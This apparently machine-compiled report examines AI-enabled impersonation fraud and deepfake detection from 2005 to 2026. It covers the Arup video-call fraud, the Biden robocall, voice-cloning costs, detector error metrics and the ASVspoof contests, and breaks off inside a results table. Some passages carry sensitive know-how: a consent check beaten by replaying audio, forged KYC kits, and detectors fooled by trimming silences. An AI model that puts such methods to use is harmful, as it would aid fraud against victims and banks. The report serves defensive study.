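# The Offense-Defense Balance in AI-Enabled Impersonation, 2005–2026

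## What does it mean for detection to keep pace with impersonation?

Security researchers use "impersonation" to mean an attempt to convince a human or a machine that one is a particular real person, or a genuine live person. Forged signatures and stolen uniforms are old methods. A newer one is the deepfake, which is audio, images or video of a person made or altered with neural networks, usually to fool people. Engineers have built detectors that score a sample as genuine or fake, and research groups have run public contests to test them. Both detectors and deepfakes have improved, and which has gained on the other depends a good deal on what one counts.

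### A fraud from start to finish

In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong at Arup, a London-based architecture and design firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the British head office. It invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported the company's name a few months later.

The fraudsters had done most of their work before the meeting. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to copy their voices. Everyone in the meeting except the employee was fake, and the whole meeting was prerecorded. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext once the fake officer had given his instruction, then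 continued by instant message. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. The broadcaster RTHK (2024) reported that he learned the truth only when he later spoke to head office.

Most frauds of this kind go through the same stages. The attacker gets a sample of the target, generates the fake, delivers it, gets it past a machine or a person, and collects the money. Detection can do nothing about the sample, since the YouTube clips were genuine and public, and little about the generation, which happens on the attacker's own equipment. The first chance to detect the fake is at delivery, when a mail filter might catch the email or meeting software might score the incoming video. Another is during the call. The Arup employee had suspicions but put them aside. Police later advised people in such meetings to ask questions or have the other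 person turn their head. The Arup video was a recording and could not respond, so almost any question would have exposed it.

The last chance to stop the fraud is at the payment itself. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over a similar scheme. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) values the scheme at $129 million in its headline and at "more than $100 million" in its text. The defendants allegedly emailed accounting staff in the chief executive's name, then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a call. A fake lawyer supplied the bank details, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. In *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, the commentator Markus Brinsa recounts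 from the indictment that an employee at a New York investment bank fell for the approach and authorized a wire, but the bank's back office stopped it. The group was after about $2.85 million. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island allegedly lost about $2.68 million the same way. The deception worked on an employee both times, but a table of losses would include only the Rhode Island case.

Sometimes the identity check is automated. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a Hong Kong syndicate applied for loans online with other people's identity cards, using a face-swapping program when a lender's system asked for facial recognition. It opened 54 bank accounts and submitted up to 90 loan applications, four of which succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. In a later case, according to the Hong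 Kong government, a syndicate put deepfaked portraits on lost identity cards, passed online banks' facial recognition checks and opened 19 accounts.

### Spoofs, deepfakes and the routes they take

A spoof is a fake sample meant to fool an automatic identity check, while a bona fide sample is a real recording or image of a real person. Spoofs and deepfakes differ more in their targets than in their technology, and the same cloned voice can serve as either. For voices, King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, uses "anti-spoofing" when the target is an automated system and "deepfake detection" when the target is a human listener. He adds that current anti-spoofing systems, which specialists call countermeasures, are essentially deepfake detectors.

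Detection also depends on how a fake enters the system. In a presentation attack, someone presents the fake to a sensor, such as a printed photo or mask to a camera, or a replayed recording to a microphone. In an injection attack, someone inserts the fake into the data stream in place of the camera or microphone signal. Security Magazine points out that this may bypass controls at the point of capture. A defense that is excellent at spotting mask edges or screen glare can therefore be useless against an injected file.

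Standards bodies now treat injection as a separate problem. A European specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection and excludes presentation attack testing, while NIST, the US standards agency, added controls for injection attacks and forged media when it revised its digital identity guidelines. But some speech researchers call every spoof a presentation attack, so a claim that a product "detects presentation attacks" may or may not include injection.

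Injected fakes can also be generated live, which lets an impostor answer questions. In an unrelated payroll case, the US Department of Justice alleges that an impostor used an AI program to take on the face of a former employee during a video call with a human resources department.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector usually gives each sample a score rather than a label of "genuine" or "fake", and its operator picks a threshold above which a sample counts as fake. Here are ten invented scores, where a higher score means a more suspicious sample.

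| Kind of sample | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70 |
| Fake | 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

No threshold separates the two rows, because one genuine sample, perhaps from a bad phone line, scores 0.70 and one good fake scores 0.30. Wherever the threshold goes, the detector will accept a fake as genuine (a missed fake) or flag a genuine sample as fake (a false alarm). King regards false alarms as a fundamental difficulty because every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

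| Threshold | Missed fakes | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.40 |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where missed fakes and false alarms are equally frequent. A lower EER is better. Here the threshold is 0.50 and the EER is 20%.

The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. Five fakes and five genuine samples make 25 pairs, and the fake has the higher score in 22 of them. In the other three, the fake at 0.30 scores below the genuine samples at 0.35 and 0.70, and the fake at 0.60 scores below the genuine sample at 0.70. The AUC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

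Both numbers are convenient, and both flatter a detector somewhat. One finds the EER by looking at the answers first and choosing the threshold afterwards, which no bank can do with tomorrow's callers. It also treats the two errors as equally bad. For these reasons the organizers of ASVspoof, the main series of contests in detecting fake speech, demoted it in their latest round. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, rank detectors by a weighted cost instead. In the terms used here the formula is

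cost = β × (false-alarm rate) + (missed-fake rate),

where β combines the relative cost of the two errors with the relative frequency of genuine and fake samples. They set β at about 1.90, so that turning away a genuine speaker counts nearly twice as much as letting in a fake. The last column of the table applies that weight. The best of the three thresholds is now 0.75, at which the detector misses twice as many fakes as it does at 0.50. Nothing about the detector has changed, only somebody's view of which mistake hurts more. The lowest possible cost still comes from a threshold chosen with hindsight, so Wang and colleagues also report the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, which tests calibration as well. And neither the EER nor the AUC takes any account of how rare fakes are among ordinary calls.

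ASVspoof papers reverse the usual meanings of "miss" and "false alarm". Their detectors look for genuine speech, so a "miss" is a genuine recording that the detector rejects, and a "false alarm" is a spoof that it accepts. Higher scores also mean that a recording is more likely to be genuine. A detector with a 2% miss rate and a 30% false alarm rate in one of those papers accepts 30% of the fakes, though an outsider would think it accepts about 2%. In this report, a "missed fake" is always a fake that the detector accepts, and a "false alarm" is a genuine recording that it rejects, whatever terms the source uses.

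### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend or achieve to offset a given effort by an attacker, whereas error rates describe only the detector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance more loosely, as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders.

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states were to fight. He reasoned that when technology favors defense, states have little to gain by attacking. Military writers express the balance as a number, using the rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's force. A similar number would be useful for impersonation.

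In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives reasons to doubt that a single offense-defense balance exists. He writes about hacking, but his reasons also apply to impersonation. People use the phrase for different outcomes, including how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage results, how much leverage a weak party gains over a strong one, and how much inconvenience defenders tolerate. These outcomes can change independently, and some are barely measurable. Estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation, for example, vary by six orders of magnitude. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable", and that the useful question is whether and how AI shifts things. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense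 Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) likewise calls the overall balance for AI unclear and often contentious. The balance may also change as both sides invest more, since a review of military cases by Garfinkel and Dafoe, cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), found wide variation.

The Hong Kong cases support Lohn's argument. Measured by loans, the lenders did well, granting only four of up to 90 applications, though face checks may not explain every refusal because lenders reject applications for many reasons. Measured by accounts, the same syndicate did well, opening 54. In another case, the South China Morning Post reported that 30 of 44 attempts to open accounts with deepfaked identity cards succeeded. Measured by money, both cases were small compared with Arup, where one meeting brought in a thousand times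 as much as the loan applications.

### Four meanings of keeping pace

If no single number is enough, it helps to specify which one is meant. "Detection has kept pace" could mean any of the following.

1. The error rate stays stable, or falls, in same-period tests, where researchers run current detectors on fakes from current generators.
2. The error rate rises only slowly in cross-period tests, where researchers run a detector on fakes from generators older or newer than its training data.
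3. Attacks stay unprofitable.
4. Losses do not grow.

These meanings are easy to confuse, and detection can keep pace in one sense while falling far behind in another. In the ten-score example, suppose the five fakes now come from a new generator and score 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. With the threshold still at 0.50, the detector misses three of the five fakes instead of one, and its EER doubles to 40%. The developers then retrain it on the new fakes and bring the EER back down to 20%. An annual contest would record 20% in both years, and it would be true to report that detection had held steady. But a bank that bought the detector in the first year and never updated it would miss 60% of the new fakes. King calls detecting speech from a kind of generator that is new to the detector the other fundamental problem of the field.

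Changes in the tests also complicate same-period results. Earlier ASVspoof contests used studio-quality recordings of about 100 speakers. The latest used almost 2,000 speakers, each with their own equipment, and included attacks designed to defeat the detector. If error rates rise between two such contests, better fakes may be only part of the reason.

Detection lowers an attack's chance of success, but the attack is still profitable if that chance, multiplied by the takings, exceeds its cost. If the syndicate made all 90 loan applications, they brought in about HK$2,200 each on average, so the scheme made money only if an application cost less than that, including the stolen identity card. A modestly better face check might have made it unprofitable. The Rhode Island bank allegedly lost far more, $2.68 million. If an attempt on that scale cost $1,000, the attacker would break even with one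 success in 2,680 attempts. Even against a detector that missed only 1% of fakes, an excellent result in any contest, the attacker would expect $26,800 per attempt if nothing else stood in the way. The indictment mentions thousands of targets. Even if there were ten thousand, the alleged takings would average $12,900 per company approached, including those that never replied.

Most people care ultimately about losses, which are the measure least directly tied to detector performance. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the share that get through. If detectors halve that share while cheap tools triple the attempts, successful attacks rise by half even though detection has improved. Losses can also fall while every detector gets worse, for example if a back office holds suspicious wire transfers.

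Loss records are also erratic. The legislator who prompted the Hong Kong government's 2024 reply cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city within a year, but the police had received three deepfake fraud cases in total. The Arup case accounted for about 98% of the money in them, so the trend in recorded losses depends mostly on when that one case occurred.

### How far back the evidence goes

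A history of impersonation and detection can reasonably start in 2005, but most measurements start later. Systematic tests began around 2009 for fingerprints and in 2015 for voice. Wang and colleagues recount that the voice contests grew out of a session at the 2013 Interspeech conference and first included speech from deep neural networks in 2019. Before systematic testing began, isolated studies each used their own fakes and equipment, so it is hard to say whether a difference between two of them reflects progress or just a different experiment.

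General fraud records go back further, but they combine impersonation with every other kind of fraud. The Hong Kong government reported about 43,000 fraud cases in 2025, about 3% fewer than in 2024 and the first decline after years of increases. That total doesn't show whether deepfake fraud rose or fell. The city's police have counted deepfake cases separately only since 2023, so their figures cover about three years of the two decades in this report.

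## How much cheaper and easier has impersonation become?

In 2005, a good synthetic copy of a voice required tens of hours of studio recordings of the speaker. In 2026, a few seconds from a YouTube clip are enough, and a voice-cloning subscription costs a few dollars a month. Fraud as a whole has become cheaper by much less, because the fake is a small part of a fraudster's expenses. The record is longer for voice copying than for deepfake fraud, since speech engineers have published what their systems need since before 2005, while police have counted deepfake frauds for only a few years.

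### Four ways to copy a voice

The best commercial synthetic voices of 2005 used unit selection. According to King, who has run the field's main listening contest since 2007, engineers recorded one speaker for a few tens of hours and stored the recordings as a database of small units of sound. To produce a new sentence, the software joined the units that best fitted the text and each other. The result could sound only like the recorded speaker. Each new voice needed its own database (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*), and recordings made for other purposes were generally unsuitable. To imitate someone this way, an impostor would have needed to record that person in a studio for days. It was easier to avoid imitating a familiar voice, as in the older form of the "grandparent scam", where the caller posed as a police officer or a friend of the grandchild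 (Šlerka, 2026, *When Your Clone Calls*).

Statistical parametric synthesis, the main rival, stored a mathematical model of the voice instead of the recordings. The model converted text into numbers describing the sound, and a program called a vocoder turned those numbers into a waveform. Engineers could adapt the model to a new speaker with a small sample of that person's speech. Researchers had shown this by 1998, and by 2009 they were working with very small samples. The speech tended to sound muffled or buzzy, and few listeners would have taken it for human. But the speaker verification systems of the time relied on much the same statistical model of a voice as the synthesizers did, and King reports that synthetic speech was very successful at fooling them despite its poor quality. It therefore became easy to fool these systems with a synthetic voice well before it became easy to fool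 people.

Neural networks returned to speech synthesis in 2013, and in 2016 Google's WaveNet showed that a network could generate a highly natural waveform. At first this only partly helped impostors, because the early neural systems couldn't adapt to new speakers as the older models could. In 2018, commercial-quality systems such as Tacotron 2 still needed studio recordings made for the purpose by a professional speaker. Teams in a 2021 contest had less than 10 hours of the target speaker's speech, plus a larger pool of other people's. King says this matched ordinary commercial practice.

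Zero-shot cloning did away with training on the target. King's example is VALL-E, which works rather like a chatbot continuing a text:

1. An encoder turns about three seconds of the target's speech into a string of codes.
2. The model receives those codes along with the new words, and predicts the next code.
3. It adds that code to the string and predicts another, so that the string continues in the same voice.
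4. A decoder turns the new codes into sound.

Nothing in the model changes from one target to the next.

The drop from 20 hours of recorded speech to three seconds is a factor of 24,000. Measured from the 2021 contest, where the upper limit was 10 hours, it is at most 12,000. Both figures probably overstate the gain to a fraudster. A company needed hours of speech for a product that could read any text aloud to paying customers, while a fraudster may need only one frightened sentence over a phone line. Fraudsters had reportedly used AI to imitate a chief executive by 2019, according to Sun and colleagues, when commercial systems still needed hours of speech.

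King finds that three-second samples convey the physical character of a voice but not its accent, and VALL-E's demonstrations fail to reproduce a Scottish accent. He suspects that the model picks something similar from its training data instead of learning the new speaker's voice. Still, Šlerka estimates that fraud requires 3 to 10 seconds of audio, and a stranger could get 30 by asking the target for directions.

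### Who pays for the data, computing and skill

Voice cloning still requires a great deal of recorded speech, but the attacker no longer has to supply it. VALL-E was trained on about 50,000 hours of speech, at least a thousand times as much as a typical unit selection database contains. Computing requirements have also risen. Late unit selection voices were light enough to run on small devices, whereas training a comparable modern system from scratch can occupy eight graphics processors for a week. But the developer pays for that training only once, and attackers then use the finished model through a website or download it, so their own computing bill has fallen to almost nothing.

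Impersonation also takes less skill than it used to. Building a vocoder once took great expertise, but now a customer can upload a file and get a fake that fools a relative, at a price close to zero. Getting past a detector as well takes more skill, and King sorts such fakes by effort. A fake from a commercial voice-building service takes little or no skill, but detectors catch it readily because it comes from a known model. With medium effort, an attacker makes small changes to an open-source model on rented computers, which King puts within reach of a typical computer science undergraduate. He cites a 2024 experiment in which almost trivial changes of this kind defeated some detectors, though he thinks developers can probably harden detectors against them. Fooling an up-to-date detector may take high effort, in which an attacker modifies a model substantially or builds a new one, and training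 may cost a few thousand dollars.

Those thousands of dollars are a fixed cost, though. If a hundred groups share a new $3,000 generator, each pays $30. Criminals do seem to favor sharing, since *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports threat intelligence that they trade tools, prompts and access more than they develop their own AI. How long a detector keeps its advantage against low-effort fakes then depends on how soon someone sells the tools to make high-effort ones.

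### Faces and live calls

The history of face fakes is shorter and harder to quantify. The word "deepfake" first appeared in 2017, and the early examples, which commonly showed celebrities or politicians saying ridiculous things, were relatively easy to spot (Palmer, 2026, *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*). Šlerka writes that an attacker with an online service or a home computer can now do in minutes what once took a large film studio. The software either generates the target's face and movements or matches the lips to fake audio, but it still can't keep a face perfectly consistent. The Hong Kong loan syndicate used face swaps against automated checks in 2022 and 2023, but the Arup meeting of January 2024 was a recording. By early 2026, attackers had video tools that could respond to a victim during the call, according to Kamil Malinka of Brno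 University of Technology, whom Šlerka interviewed.

Malinka thinks live voice fakes lag behind live video fakes, and that attackers almost always play a prepared recording. Faking a voice live requires voice conversion, in which the impostor speaks and software re-creates the speech in the target's voice. Older systems learned from recordings of both people reading the same sentences, which an impostor couldn't easily get from a victim. Newer systems don't need such recordings. King lists research systems with delays of 24, 50 and 71 milliseconds, and judges 50 short enough for conversation. But to work this fast, the software can't wait for the end of the sentence, so it has to copy most of the impostor's own rhythm and intonation.

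Malinka expects good live conversion to be commonly available within about three years, but at least one gang may already have it. US prosecutors allege that the group they charged in November 2026 mimicked executives' voices on calls, in a scheme under way by October 2024, though the voices may not have been live.

### What people have paid

The best-documented fake is a robocall that thousands of voters received two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. A clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the call. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, obtained his emails. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows that Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning and had two versions of the audio by 10:13. His father paid the acquaintance $150 on his behalf.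 The acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that making the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to a copy of the story in the AI Incident Database. Reuters reported that Kramer said he paid another $500 to have the calls sent.

In 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services. NBC Miami reported that only two charged for a custom clone, and that four required only a ticked box to confirm the speaker's permission. A fifth, Resemble AI, required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing a recording aloud from a computer. Only Descript had a somewhat effective safeguard, which was to require a specific spoken statement of consent. NBC therefore counted five services with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* faults four for failing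 to take basic steps.

List prices haven't kept falling since. Speechify was one of the free services in the 2025 test. By July 2026, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), its voice-over product offered cloning only on paid plans, which started at $19 a month, billed annually. The complaint asks regulators to act against the company, so the Federation had good reason to stress how cheap the service was, yet the price it reported is the highest list price in the table below. The Federation also found that opening an account required only an email address, and that the software didn't check whether users had read the displayed script aloud.

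Criminal prices are harder to establish. Šlerka mentions OnlyFake, a site that sold fake identity documents. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) describes a larger set of goods that Eric Huber, a fraud specialist at TD Bank, presented at a security conference in March 2026: a Social Security number, a background report, a card printer and an AI face generator. Together they were enough to open a bank account with a real name and a fake face in under five minutes.

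| Date | What the money bought | Cost | Kind of figure | Source and its interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | One voice clone, six services | Free at four, $1 and $5 at the others | List price | NBC Miami, on a test by a group seeking stricter rules |
| July 2026 | Speechify plan with cloning | $19 a month, or about $228 up front | List price | Consumer Federation of America, asking regulators to act |
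| 2024 | Fake identity document | From $15 | Criminal market | Šlerka, investigative reporter |
| March 2026 | Kit for opening a bank account | Under $300 | Criminal market | American Banker, on a talk by a bank's fraud specialist |
| January 2024 | Biden audio, fee to its maker | $150 | Regulator's record | FCC, prosecuting its own case with payment records |
| January 2024 | Biden audio, maker's own outlay | $1 | Participant's statement | AI Incident Database, quoting the maker, who wants to warn the public |
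| January 2024 | Sending the Biden calls | $500 | Participant's statement | Reuters, quoting Kramer, who says he meant to expose the danger |
| 2025 | Training a new voice generator | A few thousand dollars | Expert estimate | King, academic who also advises industry |

All the figures in the table date from 2024 or later, so they can't show how prices fell from 2005. The evidence for a long decline in prices is King's history of what each method needed. Most of the people who produced the figures also have some reason to make impersonation look cheap. The $150 figure is the most reliable because it comes from payment records, and it mostly paid for a person's time.

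### The rest of the fraud

FCC Commissioner Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, wrote that the recording took only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. That is fair for the recording, but it leaves out most of the operation. Kramer's known spending was $650, including $1 for the software, for 9,581 calls, or about 7 cents a call. He also did a good deal of unpaid work. He wrote the script, adding "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. He searched campaign finance filings for a local Democrat whose phone number could appear on the caller ID, and he supplied the list of likely Democratic voters. Investigators identified him by tracing the calls back through the phone companies, and the FCC fined him $6 million.

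Kramer wasn't after money, but impersonators who want money need more people. Šlerka tells of an American woman, Sharon Brightwell, who heard what seemed to be her daughter sobbing about a car accident. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer took over the call and asked for bail money, and Brightwell gave a courier the cash in a box. According to Šlerka, the standard method is for the voice clone to deliver a short emotional speech before a person takes over, so nobody has to imitate the relative live.

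The alleged $129 million scheme in the US took more preparation. Brinsa describes an email that the group allegedly sent to a bank employee through an e-signature platform. It came with a confidentiality agreement and told the employee which outside lawyer to phone. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script, which someone had to think up without any help from voice cloning. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had yet.

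Fraudsters also need accounts to receive the money, and AI has made these cheaper to open. Šlerka notes that fraudsters use deepfakes to open accounts in other people's names for laundering. NASCUS's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026) describes ProKYC, a ready-made kit that Nigerian scam rings use against "know your customer" checks, in which a bank compares a selfie with an identity document. The kit adds false location data to its forged pictures, so one taken in Nigeria appears to come from Sydney. Huber's $300 basket serves the same purpose, and a second account should cost less because the printer is reusable. But someone still has to get the money out before the bank freezes the account.

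The largest remaining cost is probably labor. In August 2026, Huber gave another talk, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, about the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Many of them specialize in "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds an online relationship over a long period and then takes the victim's savings. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports that specialist suppliers sell the gangs translation software, reply generators and systems for managing victims. *The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds, from the same talk, that a dashboard sets each worker's daily contact targets and tracks every victim from first message to final payment. Workers load the victim's profile and an invented persona into a program called Editone, which drafts the replies and has built-in voice cloning.

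The scams still rely on workers, however, many of them trafficked people in Cambodia and Myanmar who face punishment if they miss their quotas. Huber said that the tools do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". A worker can now handle victims whose languages they don't speak, and presumably more victims overall, but each one still takes some of a worker's time. The money from those who pay has to cover the cost of the time spent on the many who never do.

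Interpol estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, according to NASCUS. That is far below 24,000, but it is loose evidence about costs. Profits also rise when victims hand over more, and the gangs that adopt AI first may already have been better run.

The amount of recorded speech an attacker needs from the target has fallen by about four orders of magnitude, the only measured fall of that size among the attacker's inputs. Time has fallen by a factor of at least 60, comparing 20 hours of recording for a unit selection voice with 20 minutes for the Biden audio, and by more if engineering is included. The money needed for a fake must have dropped steeply too, since the older method required a studio and specialists. Target research, delivery, laundering and labor have become cheaper in some respects, but nothing suggests a fall on that scale. Further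 cuts in the price of a clone would make little difference to ordinary fraud, since even a tenfold cut would have saved Kramer's magician only 90 cents. Reducing the labor spent on each victim by the same factor would make a very large difference, and suppliers to the compounds already sell software for that purpose.

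## What do the voice anti-spoofing contests show since 2015?

Speaker verification software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample of the person the caller claims to be, and some banks use it in place of a password. Researchers showed well before 2015 that it would accept fakes. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado et al., 2019) describes a test with 20 speakers in which the software rejected every human impostor but accepted over 70% of synthetic recordings. In a larger test of about 300 speakers, two systems accepted 86% and 81%. Replay attacks, which need no synthesis, also worked. When experimenters joined recordings of a person saying digits and played them back, acceptance rose from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female ones.

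In one study, even converted speech that listeners could easily spot raised the share of impostors accepted by the most robust of five systems from 3% to over 17%. Another team optimized artificial sounds that no listener would take for speech, and these raised one system's equal error rate (EER) from 10% to almost 80%. An EER above 50% is worse than guessing, and means the system generally scored the artificial sounds as a better match for the customer's voice than the customer's own speech.

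One early detector caught converted voices with an equal error rate (EER) under 3%, and another caught replays with an EER of 1%. But the same researchers usually made both the fakes and the detector, and *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) reports that most detectors had been trained on the same method they were supposed to catch. The contest it describes, the first ASVspoof, gave every entrant the same fakes.

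### The 2015 contest and its one hard attack

The genuine speech in 2015 came from 106 people, recorded in the same semi-anechoic chamber with no background noise. The organizers faked their voices with ten methods, seven of them voice conversion and three speech synthesis. Teams could train on examples of five methods. The other five appeared only in the final test, which had 9,404 genuine recordings and 184,000 fakes, most of them a second or two long. Teams could also enter systems trained on outside data, but these didn't count for the ranking.

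Sixteen teams entered, and the best had an average EER of 1.211%, with 0.408% on the five known attacks and 2.013% on the five unknown ones. The higher error on unknown attacks came almost entirely from one attack, not from a general weakness against new fakes, according to a longer account of the contest by Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *ASVspoof*. The winner's EER was 8.49% on that attack, which used MaryTTS, a free text-to-speech program. On the other four unknown attacks it averaged 0.394%, slightly better than on the known ones. MaryTTS therefore contributed about 70% of the winner's average error. Every other team did far worse on MaryTTS, including the team with the best score on known attacks (0.003%), which had an EER of 26% on it.

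MaryTTS was the only one of the ten attacks that joined pieces of recorded speech. The other nine used a vocoder, eight of them the same one, and most detectors had in effect learned to recognize vocoders. MaryTTS was also the best of the ten at fooling a speaker verification system, raising its equal error rate from 0.42% to 45.79% with only 40 recorded utterances from each target.

Wu and colleagues pointed out that fraudsters would probably concentrate on whichever attack worked best, so the error rate on the hardest attacks might be more representative than the average. By that measure, the first contest's result was about 8.5%, compared with an average of 1.2%. The averaging also allowed a different threshold for each attack, which no bank could do in practice. With a single threshold for all ten attacks, the teams' equal error rates were about 65% higher on average.

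### Replay, neural speech and compressed sound

Replay requires no expertise, and the 2015 organizers conceded that it might be the most common attack in practice. The 2017 contest tested only replay attacks. Volunteers had recorded short phrases on phones and tablets, and the organizers had those recordings played back and re-recorded with dozens of combinations of room, loudspeaker and microphone. The genuine speech came from 42 speakers. The attacks were easier to carry out than real ones because the organizers replayed clean digital copies instead of recording anyone covertly.

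King reports that 49 teams entered the 2017 contest and that the best system combined several features and classifiers. Researchers later found digital silence in some of the recordings and traces of telephone equipment in others. A detector could use these to sort some recordings correctly without learning anything about replay, so it is hard to say how much of the measured performance came from detecting replay and how much came from these flaws in the data.

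The 2019 contest returned to studio recordings of about 100 speakers and combined synthesis, voice conversion and replay. Listeners couldn't distinguish some of its neural fakes from real speech, according to Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *ASVspoof 2019*. All 62 teams beat the organizers' two baseline detectors, often by a wide margin. As in 2015, a few attacks and acoustic conditions accounted for most of the differences in performance. This time the organizers simulated the replays by computer, which let them control the room and equipment. Results on the simulated replays were promising, but detectors did substantially worse on real ones, probably because real rooms have background noise.

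Nautsch and colleagues also stopped ranking by EER and instead used a "tandem" metric, which scores the detector and a speaker verification system together, so that a missed fake matters less if the verifier would have rejected it anyway. This better reflects what a bank needs, but it makes the 2019 ranking hard to compare with the earlier ones.

In 2021 the organizers split the contest into three tasks: fakes sent over telephone lines, replays, and deepfakes like those posted online. They passed recordings through phone networks or compressed them with formats such as MP3. King reports that 54 teams took part and that none of their deepfake detectors worked well against unfamiliar methods. Almost all of the detectors, according to later analysis, relied on flaws in the silent parts of the recordings. A fraudster could presumably defeat such a detector by trimming the pauses.

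### From hand-made features to models trained on ordinary speech

Each generation of detectors has depended on a different kind of clue. In 2015 most teams designed the clues by hand and used a simple classifier. Phase, which describes how the waves that make up a sound line up in time, was a popular choice. Vocoders simplified phase because human hearing is fairly insensitive to it, and detectors could look for that simplification until someone built a voice converter that copied the phase of the impostor's own speech. The 2015 winner combined two summaries of the sound spectrum, one modeled partly on the inner ear, and passed them to an ordinary statistical model.

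Todisco, Delgado and Evans (2016), in *A New Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing*, argued that better features would still improve detection more than better classifiers would. They built their feature with a tool popular in music research that spaces frequency bands like musical notes. It gave the best results yet on the 2015 contest data, and the organizers made it the baseline for the 2017 contest.

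The next detectors were neural networks that learned their own features from the contest data. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) calls them the first generation of modern detectors. These networks performed well on familiar data but tended to rely on cues such as the length of silences and very high frequencies, which is consistent with what went wrong in 2021.

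The second generation starts from a self-supervised speech model, which someone has usually trained for other purposes:

1. A large network learns to predict a speech sound from the sounds around it, using up to hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary recordings. Nobody has to label them.
2. The detector's developers attach a small classifier to the network.
3. They train the combination on labeled examples of genuine and fake speech.

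By the third step, the network has already learned a lot about real speech, while a detector trained only on contest data has to learn this, along with everything else, from a few thousand recordings. Lopez and colleagues report that detectors of this kind rely mainly on the frequencies that carry speech. The 2021 rules barred these models, but researchers applied them to the same data after the contest and achieved lower error rates.

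Size alone doesn't explain the gain. Lopez and colleagues trained five such detectors on the 2019 data and ran them on ten test sets. The best, built on the billion-parameter model Wav2Vec2 XLS-R, averaged an EER of 3.6%. A version less than a third as large averaged 4.3%. A detector built on Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, averaged 11.3%. Training a model to transcribe speech encourages it to ignore how a voice was produced, which may be why Whisper makes a poor detector. More elaborate classifiers on top of the speech model made little difference.

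### What ASVspoof 5 measured

ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, was the first contest in the series designed to measure what pretrained models contribute. In the closed condition, teams could use only the contest's training data. In the open condition, they could add outside data and pretrained models, provided these did not overlap with the test data. The genuine speech came from almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks.

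The organizers also helped the attackers by giving them detectors to practice against. They trained these detectors on fakes built by one group of volunteers, and a second group tuned its own generators against the detectors before cloning the voices for the test. None of the test's 16 attacks appeared in the training data. This time the organizers cut the silence from the beginning and end of each test recording.

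Fifty-three teams took part in the 2024 contest, ASVspoof 5. Wang and colleagues report that two baseline detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates (EERs) of 29% and 36%. The EER is the error rate at the setting where a detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. The best entry in the closed condition, where teams could train only on the supplied data, had an EER of 8.61%. The open condition also allowed outside data and pretrained models, and the best entry there had an EER of 2.59%. Of the 34 open entries, 22 had a lower EER than the closed winner.

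Some teams entered only one of the two conditions, so the gap between the winners could partly reflect who took part. Comparing teams that entered both is fairer. The table shows the five of these teams that ranked highest in the open condition, plus T47, which used no self-supervised model in either condition.

| Team | Closed EER | Open EER | Self-supervised model in open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
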